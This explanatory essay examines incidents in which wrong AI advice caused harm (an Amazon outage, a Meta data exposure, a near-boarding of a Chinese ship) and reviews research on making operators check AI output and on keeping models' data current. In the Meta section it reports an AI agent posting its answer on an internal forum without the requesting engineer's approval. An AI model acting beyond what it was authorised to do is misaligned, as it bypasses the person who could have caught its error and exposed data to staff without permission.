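Amazon's shopping website had several outages within a week in early March. In one of them, according to Amazon's public statement, an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". The tool probably looked up the wiki page when it answered, in which case retraining it would not have removed the error. The word "inferred" suggests that the tool drew a conclusion the page didn't state. If so, an engineer who opened the page might have found no sentence to compare with the advice.

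Amazon also says that the cause was "unrelated to AI", because its systems let a "user error" have a broader impact than it should have. But at least four things went wrong: nobody updated the wiki, the tool gave wrong advice, the engineer acted on it, and nothing contained the effect. Amazon names the last as the cause. It is sensible to fix that first, since limiting how far a change can spread also protects against errors unrelated to AI, but the other three failures still matter.

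In *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, the Financial Times, which broke the story, quotes a briefing note for a meeting of Amazon's retail engineers. The note mentioned a "trend of incidents" in recent months with a "high blast radius", meaning that each did widespread damage. It listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, and said that safeguards for some new uses of generative AI were "not yet fully established". Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, adds that the Financial Times saw two versions of the document, and that someone had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. The deletion may have been meant to correct a mistake or to soften an embarrassing finding.

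The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon's denial concerns a few outages within one week, whereas the original note described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. Amazon says none of the week's incidents involved AI-written code, but an "AI-assisted change" could also be one that an engineer wrote after asking an AI tool for advice. Even a confirmed trend would not show that AI was raising the error rate. If engineers used AI for half of all changes, about half of the incidents would involve AI even if it did not affect the error rate.

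According to the headline of Roytburg's article, the wiki advice caused the website's crash, but Amazon didn't say in its statement which outage the advice led to. One outage lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out. Tom's Hardware reports that Amazon attributed it to an erroneous code deployment. The engineer who followed the advice could have made that deployment, but no source reports this.

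Amazon and the press also disagree about the remedy. Ars Technica reported a new approval rule in its headline, *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), but Amazon says no such rule exists. Roytburg, citing CNBC, reports that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, promised staff "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. That could mean extra automated tests rather than new sign-offs, so Amazon's denial and CNBC's report may both be accurate.

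### A forum answer at Meta

An engineer at Meta asked an AI agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), the answer should have gone only to the engineer, but the agent posted it on the forum without approval. An employee followed the answer, which was wrong, and for almost two hours staff could see company and user data they had no permission to view. Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton said nobody had mishandled user data.

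The agent's post exposed no data itself, and the harm began only when someone acted on it, although headlines focused on the "rogue" agent. The lack of approval still mattered, because the engineer who had asked for the analysis might have spotted the error before passing the answer on. If the engineer and the colleague each independently caught half of such errors, a quarter would get past both, compared with half when only the colleague checks.

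Clayton said that the employee knew a bot had written the answer, because a footer said so and the employee's reply in the thread acknowledged it. Clayton added that the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the answer had "known better, or did other checks". According to Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026), an employee told The Information, which first reported the incident, that other security issues also contributed. Nobody has reported what the agent based its answer on. It may have used an old page, as Amazon's tool did, or made the answer up.

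### A false report about a Chinese ship

The mistake in military intelligence could have done far more harm. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that circulated in the US military in the spring, during the war with Iran. The report said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military prepared to intercept the ship.

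The claim came from a chatbot that an analyst had asked about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public sources with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the material on board, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, which summarises CNN's story. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. As The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* notes, the result looked like any other report, and commanders treated it as accurate. Aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials read the report more closely, found that its contents came from a chatbot, and halted the operation.

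CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. Many outlets called the error a hallucination, meaning a statement that a language model invents. But the chatbot might also have misread a real item on the manifest, such as a machine part with both civilian and nuclear uses. Anyone who looked for the evidence behind an invented finding would discover that there was none, but catching a misread item might require knowledge of the equipment.

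CNN's sources also offered reasons for the mistake. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports that some officials felt AI was putting pressure on analysts to work faster, and that several sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny. The second claim fits the mammogram experiment, in which less experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions more often. But these are the sources' impressions, and nobody has reported the age or experience of the analyst in this case.

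### What each operator could have checked

Amazon and Meta have not published what their engineers saw, so the checks listed for them below are only plausible ones.

| | Amazon | Meta | Chinese ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | Not public | Not public | The ship carries nuclear weapons components |
| What the AI drew on | An outdated internal wiki | Unknown | Public sources and signals intelligence |
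| Possible situational check | Look at how the live system is set up, or ask the team that runs it | Try the change on a test copy and see who can open the data | Read the original intelligence on the manifest without the chatbot |
| What limited the damage | Not public | The access ended after almost two hours | Officials reviewed the report before the boarding |

Reading the original intelligence on the ship would show whether the chatbot had misread it, but not whether the intelligence itself was wrong. A photograph of the cargo or a record from the port where the ship loaded would be a more independent check, though such evidence may not have existed.

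Under the checking rule, the loss $L$ from a clash between two nuclear powers is so large that reading the original intelligence would be worthwhile even if chatbots were wrong only once in several thousand answers. The analyst may not have seen it that way, because this was one report among many and the loss became obvious only when commanders decided to board. Requiring someone to recheck the evidence whenever a report leads to the use of force would put the check where $L$ is largest. The review that stopped the boarding came at roughly that point, but TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that nobody has disclosed what verification, if any, took place earlier.

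The Meta employee knew from a notice that a bot had written the answer, and acted on it anyway. The commanders apparently had no such notice, because the second use of AI had put the chatbot's answer into the form of an analyst's report. A label might have prompted someone to look at the ship report sooner, but Meta's experience suggests that a label alone is not enough.

Operators made similar mistakes long before language models. *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (Weinschenk, 2026), a paper for the data-centre advisory body Uptime Institute, compares the Amazon and Meta incidents with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Staff there trusted a faulty panel light which, like the old wiki, gave no sign that it was wrong. They did not verify the state of the equipment, and their response led to a partial meltdown.

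### How incidents reach the public

Journalists hear about outages that customers notice, leaks that employees describe and operations that worry someone enough to talk. The ship story came out months later because four people spoke to CNN anonymously. If the chatbot had wrongly cleared a ship that did carry weapons parts, no aircraft would have taken off, and officials would have had no reason to review the report. Public reports therefore probably include too few omission errors. Interviews can reveal some of them. Weinschenk describes data-centre staff who concentrated so hard on scanning QR codes that they overlooked visible leaks of fuel and coolant, an error that newspapers would be unlikely to report.

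Many companies don't keep the records they would need to count their own cases. In a 2025 survey by BSI, Britain's national standards body, 32% of business leaders said their organisation had a process for logging problems or inaccuracies with AI tools, and 29% said it had one for managing AI incidents.

When an incident does become public, the company often contests the cause. In an earlier dispute over its cloud service, AWS, Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and called the Financial Times's claim of a second event "entirely false", but Futurism wrote that Amazon's AI coding tool had caused at least two AWS outages. A list of incidents could therefore include one or two, depending on the source used. Severity labels also differ between companies. "Sev 1" is the highest level at Amazon, according to Roytburg, but the second-highest at Meta.

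Retellings also change details. Weinschenk writes that Amazon described the wiki incident as part of a "trend", but that word comes from the briefing note, not from Amazon's statements about the wiki. Her summary of the Meta incident leaves out the forum and has one engineer asking the AI for help and acting on its answer. TechRadar's headline refers to "nuclear arms" on the Chinese ship, whereas CNN's sources spoke of components. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* quotes a letter in which Democratic senators asked for an investigation of the ship case and of reports that "an AI-targeting platform" relied on outdated data at Minab. The platform's role in that strike is still unproven.

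Incident databases have the same problems because they draw on the same coverage. The AI Incident Database, which anyone can submit reports to, lists the Meta case as number 1471. Its count of incidents depends on what people notice and submit, so it would rise if newspapers covered AI more closely, even if mistakes became rarer. The OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) is an entry in a monitor that uses AI to summarise news articles. It refers to "Meta's OpenClaw", although Clayton had only compared Meta's own agent to OpenClaw, an open-source platform. This error illustrates the risk of treating an AI-written summary as a record of what happened.

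Hindsight makes a skipped check look more reckless than it may have been. Suppose AI advice is wrong in 2% of 1,000 decisions, engineers check one decision in ten, and a check catches 80% of errors. The 900 unchecked decisions produce 18 harmful mistakes, and the 100 checked ones produce 0.4. An investigator who studies only the mistakes will find that 98% of them followed a skipped check, but won't see that 98% of skipped checks did no harm. Clayton's remark that other checks would have avoided the incident could be made about nearly all of these mistakes.

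### What managers report in surveys

Surveys include people whose mistakes never make the news. The most relevant survey is by the market-research company GWI and is reported in ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, which also gives figures from ISC2, a professional body for cybersecurity. DecisionMarketing's *British bosses now ask AI whether they should use AI* describes a survey by the software company Confluent, and Salivio's *UK marketers fail to check AI outputs, survey finds* (2026) covers one by the digital agency Reading Room.

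| Sponsor | Who answered | Main answer |
|---|---|---|
| GWI | UK business leaders | 56% had made a major decision on an AI-generated insight that proved wrong or misleading |
| ISC2 | Cybersecurity professionals | Nine in ten said AI-recommended actions had led to incorrect outcomes |
| Confluent | 200 senior UK executives | 70% second-guess their own judgement when AI disagrees |
| Reading Room | 75 senior marketing leaders in large UK organisations | 27% always review AI output before using it, and 12% rarely or almost never do |
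| Uptime Institute | Data-centre managers | 40% named fewer human errors as a potential benefit of AI, down 11 points in a year |

GWI also found that two-thirds of leaders had unknowingly acted on out-of-date data or insights. This is the only one of these results directly about outdated information, but it doesn't seem to be limited to AI. A manager who relied on last year's sales spreadsheet could have answered yes. Trusting data without question is not confined to AI users either. In a 2025 survey of 500 decision-makers in Britain, the United States and the Netherlands, 77% said they only sometimes or rarely question the data they rely on every day, according to DecisionMarketing's *Data overload puts actionable intelligence ‘out of reach’*.

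ITPro gives no sample size or question wording for GWI's survey, and at least one of its figures is garbled. It says that "more than half (26%)" of leaders reported financial losses. Even if the 26% is a share of all leaders and only the 56% who had made a bad decision had losses, slightly less than half of that smaller group would have reported them.

GWI has a commercial interest in these answers because it sells survey data about consumers. Its *AI without insight is just noise, so what’s the magic formula* offers that data for training models, among other uses. GWI's chief executive, Tom Smith, responded to the survey by recommending "fresh, representative evidence from real people at scale", which is close to what GWI sells. Confluent has a similar interest because it sells data streaming. ITPro's *Swamped with decisions to make, managers turn to AI*, apparently about the same Confluent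 survey, reports that 71% of leaders say data are out of date on arrival and that 67% plan to invest in data streaming. Sponsors choose which questions to ask and which results to publicise, though that does not make the answers false.

BSI, ISC2 and the Uptime Institute are the most independent of the sponsors, since their main business is neither AI nor data. But they sell standards, certificates or training, so worry about AI could bring them customers too. Uptime's result also reflects what managers expect rather than how many errors they have seen.

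The answers about checking are more informative than the answers about harm, because managers can describe their own habits even if they have never discovered an error. In GWI's survey, 29% said they verify AI output most of the time and 31% only occasionally, while 36% cross-check it with a different AI tool. A second tool may catch an answer that the first one invented, but it is a poor check for outdated information when both draw on the same old pages, as the pump plant's tablet and adviser did.

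Some of these figures are rough because the samples are small. Reading Room's 27% is about 20 of 75 respondents. If those 75 were a random sample, the true share could easily be anywhere from 17% to 37%, and Salivio doesn't describe how the agency chose them.

None of the surveys gives a rate per decision. Suppose every leader in GWI's survey has made $n$ major decisions with AI, and each had the same independent chance $r$ of resting on a wrong insight that later came to light. The share with at least one such decision is

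$$1 - (1 - r)^n$$

For this to equal 56%, $r$ must be about 8% if each leader has made ten decisions, but only about 0.8% if each has made a hundred. GWI's headline figure is consistent with both rates, which would lead an operator to very different conclusions about whether checking is worth the time.

The true error rate could also be higher than either estimate, because leaders can report only the mistakes they discovered. The undercount is probably largest for outdated information. The two-thirds who said they had unknowingly acted on it must have found out later, and the remaining third includes anyone still unknowingly relying on an old figure.

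## Trials of ways to make operators check

An employer who wants operators to check AI advice can change when the advice appears, what the screen shows beside it, how operators train, or who approves the decision. Trials of these changes often focus on how rarely people follow wrong advice, which can be misleading on its own. Suppose three mechanics each ask an AI adviser the same 100 questions, and it answers 80 correctly. Without the adviser, each mechanic would get 60% right.

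| Mechanic | Right answers, advice correct (80) | Right answers, advice wrong (20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Rejects everything and decides alone | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Checks each answer against the maker's sheet | 76 | 10 | 86 |

The mechanic who checks misses half the errors and wrongly rejects four good answers. The mechanic who ignores the adviser does best of the three on the 20 questions with wrong advice, but worst overall. A remedy that only made people distrust the adviser would also look like a success on those questions, so a trial has to report both columns.

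### Deciding first, waiting and asking

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick judgement at the moment of decision. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve this purpose.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways to make people check an AI's advice, using 199 paid online participants. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace with one lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time, because it had overlooked the item with the most carbohydrates. Participants could catch the mistake by looking carefully at the photograph.

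In one design, participants answered alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answers. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in a third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. For comparison, some participants immediately saw the suggestion and an explanation, and others had no AI.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
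| Followed the wrong suggestion | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient, all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The forcing steps more than tripled the share of right choices when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those cases. Across all cases, the forcing steps brought no significant gain, possibly because people also rejected more good suggestions. The bottom row, which can be calculated from the others because the AI was right three-quarters of the time, shows a five-point drop, but this comes from rounded averages and could be chance.

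If the drop is real, a forcing step raises accuracy by 19 points when the advice is wrong and lowers it by 5 when the advice is right. It then improves overall accuracy only if more than $5/(19+5)$, or about 21%, of the advice is wrong. If 2% of the advice were wrong, the step would lower overall accuracy by about 4.5 points. A plant would do better to require the step only for questions where the advice is likely to be wrong, such as those about recently modified equipment.

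The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show whether deciding first works better than waiting. But a 30-second wait adds more than eight hours per 1,000 questions, while a button adds only a click to each. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and they tended to do worse on wrong advice with the designs they liked and trusted more. A manager who picks the interface that mechanics prefer may therefore get the least checking.

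Buçinca and colleagues also report that the forcing steps helped people who enjoy demanding thought more than people who don't, but this depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, the first group improved from 2% to 11% on a strict test that required choosing both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement, while the second group improved from 3% to 6%. In choosing just the ingredient to remove, both groups improved by a similar amount, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%.

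The button tests giving advice only on request. Buçinca and colleagues included it partly because earlier research suggested that people may resist unsolicited advice that contradicts their first idea. If so, a button could reduce under-reliance as well as over-reliance, but their results don't establish this. A button also suits risk scores and alerts, which appear unasked, better than it suits the pump adviser, because the mechanic already has to ask the adviser a question.

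People who decide before seeing an AI's advice can still make many errors, both by accepting wrong advice and by rejecting correct advice. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people each answered 20 questions about meals for someone with diabetes, answering alone before seeing the AI's suggestion. When the AI was wrong, participants gave up 94 of their 203 correct answers (46%). When it was right, they kept 281 of their 481 wrong answers (58%). Because everyone answered first, the experiment can't show whether doing so reduced these errors.

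Participants then saw each question again with one of six aids. The aids included AI-generated questions meant to make participants reflect on the AI's suggestion. Neither these questions nor asking people to enter their own confidence significantly improved accuracy. With only 18 people per aid, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* says the 2021 meal study showed that making people consider why a suggestion might be wrong helps, but none of the three forcing designs in that study asked people to do this.

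### Showing the reasons and the confidence

Other remedies add information to the screen without changing the timing. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* quotes a definition of transparency as "a real-time understanding of the actions of the AI system". A transparent adviser might show its goal, its reasons for recommending an option and the outcome it predicts.

Several experiments test this with a simulated mission in which participants accept or reject advice on which uncrewed vehicle to send. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) varied the adviser's reliability and measured both acceptance of wrong advice and rejection of correct advice. This design avoids the problem in the mechanics' table. In one experiment with this kind of task, greater transparency helped people use the advice more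 accurately and work faster, so the extra information does not necessarily slow people down.

*Calibrating reliance on automated advice* combines transparency with feedback on trust. Participants whose trust was inappropriate received a message to take their time and check the display carefully. Such a message can work only if the software has an accurate estimate of the advice's current reliability. At the plant, a system still using an error rate of one in 500 would classify a mechanic's complete trust in the adviser as appropriate and send no message.

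Transparency also helps only if the screen shows the facts operators need to judge whether the advice applies. The label "for steel housings" would warn a mechanic working on an aluminium pump, but "Based on the service manual and 1,000 work orders" would reassure them.

Explaining how an AI system works before operators start may help more than showing a confidence figure beside each answer. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, instructions that described simple features of the algorithm substantially improved the joint performance of people and automation, but a valid confidence measure on each trial did not. The plant could apply the first result simply by telling mechanics that the adviser draws only on the service manual and past work orders.

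Chen and colleagues found a better result for displayed confidence, with accuracy rising significantly among the 18 people who saw it ($p = 0.004$). But these participants also saw their own confidence and were looking at each question again, so the AI's figure may not explain all of the improvement. The paper also contradicts itself on whether text or visual explanations helped, which is another reason to wait for a larger trial.

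A model with outdated data can be both highly confident and wrong, because its confidence reflects the data it has. Suppose 980 of 1,000 old work orders on housing bolts record 60 newton-metres, and the adviser reports its confidence as

$$\hat{p} = P_{\text{old}}(y = 60 \mid x) = \frac{980}{1000} = 98\%$$

Here $x$ is the mechanic's question and $P_{\text{old}}$ is the probability according to the old records. This probability was a fair estimate when every pump had a steel housing. Now 60 is right for only 12 of the 40 pumps, or 30%, but the adviser still displays 98%. Another thousand work orders from before the change would not lower the displayed figure.

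A mechanic who uses the score to decide what to check, for example by checking only answers with less than 90% confidence, will miss all 18 wrong answers about housing bolts in every 1,000 questions. Random checks against the maker's sheet would catch some of them. Low confidence is still a good reason to check, but when the equipment may have changed, high-confidence answers are worth checking too.

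### Practice with failures

Training can show operators a failure before one causes damage. Psychologists in Berlin tested this with a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raises an alarm when something breaks, diagnoses the fault and recommends a repair. The operator can check the diagnosis by opening readings such as tank levels and flow rates.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students to use a diagnostic aid and later excluded one of them. They warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half, the aid also missed two of ten faults during training. In the later test, the aid worked correctly nine times and then failed to raise an alarm for a fault. Of the students who had received only the warning, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who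 had also experienced failures in training.

By the next missed alarm, the difference had almost disappeared (22% and 18%). Students without the practice had apparently learned from the first failure in the test. Practice therefore matters most for the first real failure, which could cause an accident in a working plant.

The benefit did not extend to a different kind of failure. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite result. Trainees who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly than trainees who had only been told that failures might occur, but they did not watch the system more closely while the aid was silent. To protect against outdated advice, a plant should therefore include examples of it in training. Practice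 with silent alarms or obviously absurd answers may not help.

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey studied practice with wrong automated diagnoses in 88 engineering students. All the students had passed a test of diagnosing the faults by hand. Half received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and everyone received one after 5 or 20 correct diagnoses.

| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | No earlier failure | Earlier failure |
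|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 followed it | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 followed it | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

The number of correct diagnoses made no significant difference, although one might expect a long run of good advice to make people careless. Over the longer session, students with an early failure opened 97% of the readings they needed to verify each diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others. They took no longer overall, so the extra checking added almost no time once the training was over.

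Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, also concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The fall from 20% to 5% is consistent with this, since practice reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. Practice may also work better than instruction. The physicians in the language-model trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and planted errors still misled them.

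Eleven of the 88 students followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had opened them all, so a company that counts completed checks would have recorded them as careful operators. Four of those five seem to have looked at the readings without properly taking them in, and one appears to have noticed that they contradicted the diagnosis and followed the aid anyway.

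Neither experiment shows how long the benefit lasts. In Reichenbach's longer sessions, which took two hours, trust fell after the early failure and then began to recover. Checking stayed more thorough to the end of the session, but in a plant the effect may not last for months. The experiments also don't settle whether people came to rely on the system too little, because the main results count responses to a wrong diagnosis. Someone suspicious of every diagnosis would have scored just as well on that final trial.

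### A second person or a second AI

There is little evidence that requiring a second person to approve a decision is an effective safeguard. Parasuraman and Manzey found in their review that automation bias can affect teams as well as individuals. Two people who look at the same screen may make the same mistake, and each may assume that the other has checked.

Even if both people check as carefully as they would alone, the source they use matters more than how many people check. In the pump adviser example, 20 of 1,000 answers are again wrong, and the tablet and costs are the same as before. Each person catches 80% of the errors that the source can reveal.

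| Who checks | Errors caught | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One person with the tablet | 2 | $200,000 |
| Two people with the tablet | 2.4 | $400,000 |
| One person with the maker's sheet | 16 | $200,000 |
| Two people with the maker's sheet | 19.2 | $400,000 |

Replacing the tablet with the sheet catches 14 more errors at no extra cost, whereas adding a person who uses the tablet costs $200,000 and catches less than half an additional error.

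A second reviewer can also increase under-reliance. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers and either can block the job, the number of correct answers they block rises from 49 to about 96. The plant could reduce the effect by treating a rejection as a reason to recheck the pump, not as a final decision.

Checking one AI with another can fail in the same way, as when GPT-4 approved GPT-3.5's dangerous plan for the patient with HIV. Disagreement between two models is more informative than agreement.

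Suppose a second model repeats seven in eight of the pump adviser's errors and disagrees with 1% of its correct answers. In 1,000 answers, the two models disagree about 12 times, and the adviser is wrong in 2.5 of those cases. Checking only the disagreements against the maker's sheet costs about 2,500 dollars and catches two errors, or about 1,200 dollars per error, compared with 12,500 for checking every answer. But 18 of the 20 errors remain. A second AI can be a cheap way to find some mistakes, especially invented ones, as long as nobody assumes an answer is correct because the two models agree.

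### What a situational check should contain

Control-room staff on electricity grids already do something like a situational check. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) reports that staff work out most solutions by hand, then validate them in a simulation tool before acting. They also use real-time data. Marot and colleagues want to add an AI assistant, but warn that persuasive recommendations could erode staff's expertise. The simulation would remain a useful check on the assistant only if the two did not rely on the same faulty record of the grid's state.

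A useful check covers the current state of what the operator is about to act on, the conditions the advice assumes, and the date of the advice's source.

| | Pump | Power grid | Military target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present state | The part number on the housing | Live readings of which lines are connected | Current imagery of the building |
| Condition the advice assumes | The housing is steel | A particular line is in service | The building still belongs to the base |
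| Date of the source | When the maker last revised the torque figure, and when it changed the housing | When the grid model was last updated | When someone last confirmed the target entry |

The present state matters most because the operator can often observe it without relying on any record. But observing it isn't enough on its own, since a mechanic may read the part number correctly and still not know that the adviser's figure applies only to steel housings. The mechanic can ask the adviser which housing the figure is for, to learn what to look for, but has to confirm the housing from the pump itself.

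The operator can use the source's date to check whether a known change could have made the advice wrong. Even a page from last month is outdated if the maker revised the figure last week. If the source has no date, the operator should treat its age as unknown, even when the answer sounds current.

The five students who opened every reading and still followed the wrong diagnosis show that a tick box is not enough. A better form would ask the mechanic to write down the part number on the pump and the part number the torque applies to, then say whether they match. This would make the mechanic compare the two, though someone in a hurry could still copy the same number twice. If the numbers differ, or the mechanic can't find one of them, the bolts should stay loose until the maker confirms the torque.

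## Keeping training and reference data current

A mechanic who notices that the part numbers don't match protects one pump, but the adviser will keep recommending 60 newton-metres for the other aluminium pumps until someone discovers that its data are out of date and corrects them. Discovering the problem is often harder than correcting it, because the easiest thing to monitor is what operators ask, and their questions can stay the same while the right answers change.

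### Detecting a change in the inputs

Analysts often compare old and new inputs with the population stability index (PSI). They sort the cases from both periods into the same groups and calculate

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

where $e_i$ is the old share of cases in group $i$ and $a_i$ is the new share. Suppose 80% of the plant's questions used to concern routine servicing and 20% breakdowns, and the split is now 60/40. Then

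$$(0.6-0.8)\ln\frac{0.6}{0.8} + (0.4-0.2)\ln\frac{0.4}{0.2} \approx 0.058 + 0.139 \approx 0.20$$

By the usual rule of thumb, a value below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 means moderate change, and anything higher means significant change that calls for action. This shift is moderate. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the threshold for significant change at 0.2, and the shift's unrounded value of 0.196 is just below it.

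Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, objects that fixed PSI boundaries ignore sample size. If $n$ old cases and $m$ new ones come from the same population, then $\frac{nm}{n+m} \times \text{PSI}$ roughly follows a chi-squared distribution, which shows how large a difference chance alone would produce. When the cases are sorted into two groups, chance gives a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time. The plant's shift gives 2.9 with 30 questions from each period, which could be chance, but 9.8 with 100 from each.

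In large samples, by contrast, the PSI can rate a real change as "little change". In one of Ba's simulated examples, a bank's chatbot answers 5,000 questions a week, and the share about account balances rises from 25% to 33%. The PSI is only 0.036, or "little change", but the test statistic is about 90, far above the threshold of 9.5 for five groups. The change is certainly real, but Ba calls it small and recommends a planned adjustment of the chatbot, not an emergency one. The test shows that customers' questions have changed, but the bank would have to measure accuracy to find out whether the chatbot's answers have got worse.

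Monitoring many inputs for changes also produces many false alarms. Ba simulated 20 inputs, of which five had really changed. When each input was tested separately at the 5% level, about a quarter of the alarms were false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for multiple tests, cut that share to about 5% and still detected 91% of the real changes.

The PSI becomes infinite if a group appears in one period but not the other, as *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) points out. This would happen at the plant if mechanics typed in part numbers, because the aluminium housing's number does not appear in the earlier period. According to Ba, some analysts avoid the problem by merging groups until each has cases in both periods. Merging the aluminium housing with the steel one would reduce the PSI for housings to zero and hide the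 change that matters. Ba recommends a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which stays finite.

### Detecting a change in the right answers

The population stability index (PSI) stays at zero when concept drift changes the correct answer but not the inputs. For example, mechanics may go on typing only "housing bolts" after the maker changes the housing, or a new clinical guideline may call for a different diagnosis from the same test results.

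Monitoring the model's outputs doesn't help either. Guan and colleagues describe methods that track a model's predictions or confidence scores, which hospitals like because they don't have to wait for patients' outcomes. But an unchanged model gives the same mix of answers to the same mix of questions, even if those answers are no longer right.

Outcome monitoring can find this kind of drift because it compares the advice with what happened. Guan and colleagues describe a system that updates a calibration curve as outcomes arrive and raises an alarm when the error passes a threshold. It also identifies recent stable data that a team can use for recalibration.

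Leaks appear long after the mistakes that cause them. Suppose the plant does 100 jobs a month, the adviser leads mechanics to over-tighten a bolt in two of them, and each bolt takes six months to leak. A supervisor who waits for three leaks will act after seven and a half months, by which time mechanics will have made 15 such mistakes. At 50,000 dollars each, they cost 750,000 dollars.

Operators' overrides, the cases in which they reject the advice, give an earlier signal. If $p$ is the share of advice that is wrong, $w$ the share of wrong advice that operators reject, and $v$ the share of right advice that they reject, the override rate is

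$$pw + (1-p)v$$

With invented figures for $w$ and $v$, the plant might see the following.

| Situation | Wrong advice | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current data | 0.2% | 50% | 5% | 5.1% |
| Outdated data, same habits | 2% | 50% | 5% | 5.9% |
| Outdated data, less checking | 2% | 10% | 1% | 1.2% |

A tenfold rise in errors barely changes the override rate if mechanics' habits stay the same, and the rate falls if they have meanwhile stopped checking. A low override rate may therefore mean that the advice is good or that mechanics are not checking it. Overrides are more useful if the mechanic records a reason. The contractor would learn what to fix from three notes reading "aluminium housing, maker's sheet gives 40", even though three rejections would be too few to notice in the overall rate.

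The earliest signal may come from outside the system, in the manufacturer's notice about the new housing or a regulator's notice about a withdrawn drug. It reaches the adviser only if someone is responsible for reading these notices and knows which records they affect.

### Retraining, recalibration and withdrawal

Scheduled retraining is easy to plan and test, but a change can come at any point between two sessions. A model retrained once a year will therefore be out of date for six months on average after each change, even if good new data are available at once. The evidence doesn't support one interval for everybody. The Hong Kong hospital models ranked patients well with data up to ten years old, whereas one of the neural networks that Vela and colleagues tested deteriorated sharply after a year. Using only the newest data is also risky, as the Mass General Brigham comparison showed.

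Retraining on a trigger, such as a high PSI or a fall in accuracy, can respond sooner and avoids needless work. But a trigger on the PSI will miss the new housing, and a trigger on accuracy may set off retraining because the model's warnings worked, as in the hospital simulations where successful treatment made the model look wrong.

Guan and colleagues recommend finding out why a model's performance has dropped before choosing how to fix it. They describe a pneumonia model that failed when a new hospital used it. A causal analysis linked the drop in performance to differences between the two hospitals' policies on admission to intensive care. A team that simply retrained the model might never have noticed those differences.

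Retraining can also erase knowledge that is still correct. Guan and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting and warn that a model may lose its ability to recognise rare conditions. If the contractor retrained the adviser only on aluminium jobs, the adviser might start to recommend 40 for the twelve steel pumps. Keeping some older examples in the training set reduces this risk, as long as someone has removed or relabelled the ones that are now wrong.

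Recalibration leaves the model alone and adjusts its probabilities afterwards. A common form is

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \alpha + \beta \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the old probability, $p'$ is the corrected one, $\alpha$ moves all the estimates up or down, and $\beta$ spreads them out or pulls them together. With only two numbers to estimate, it needs fewer outcomes than retraining. It suits a model like EuroSCORE, whose rankings held up better than its percentages. It also removed most of the calibration error in the credit-risk study, although with outcomes that a lender would not yet have.

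A general correction doesn't fix a local error. If the contractor adjusted the adviser's torque to be right on average across all forty pumps, the adviser would recommend 46 newton-metres, which is wrong for every pump.

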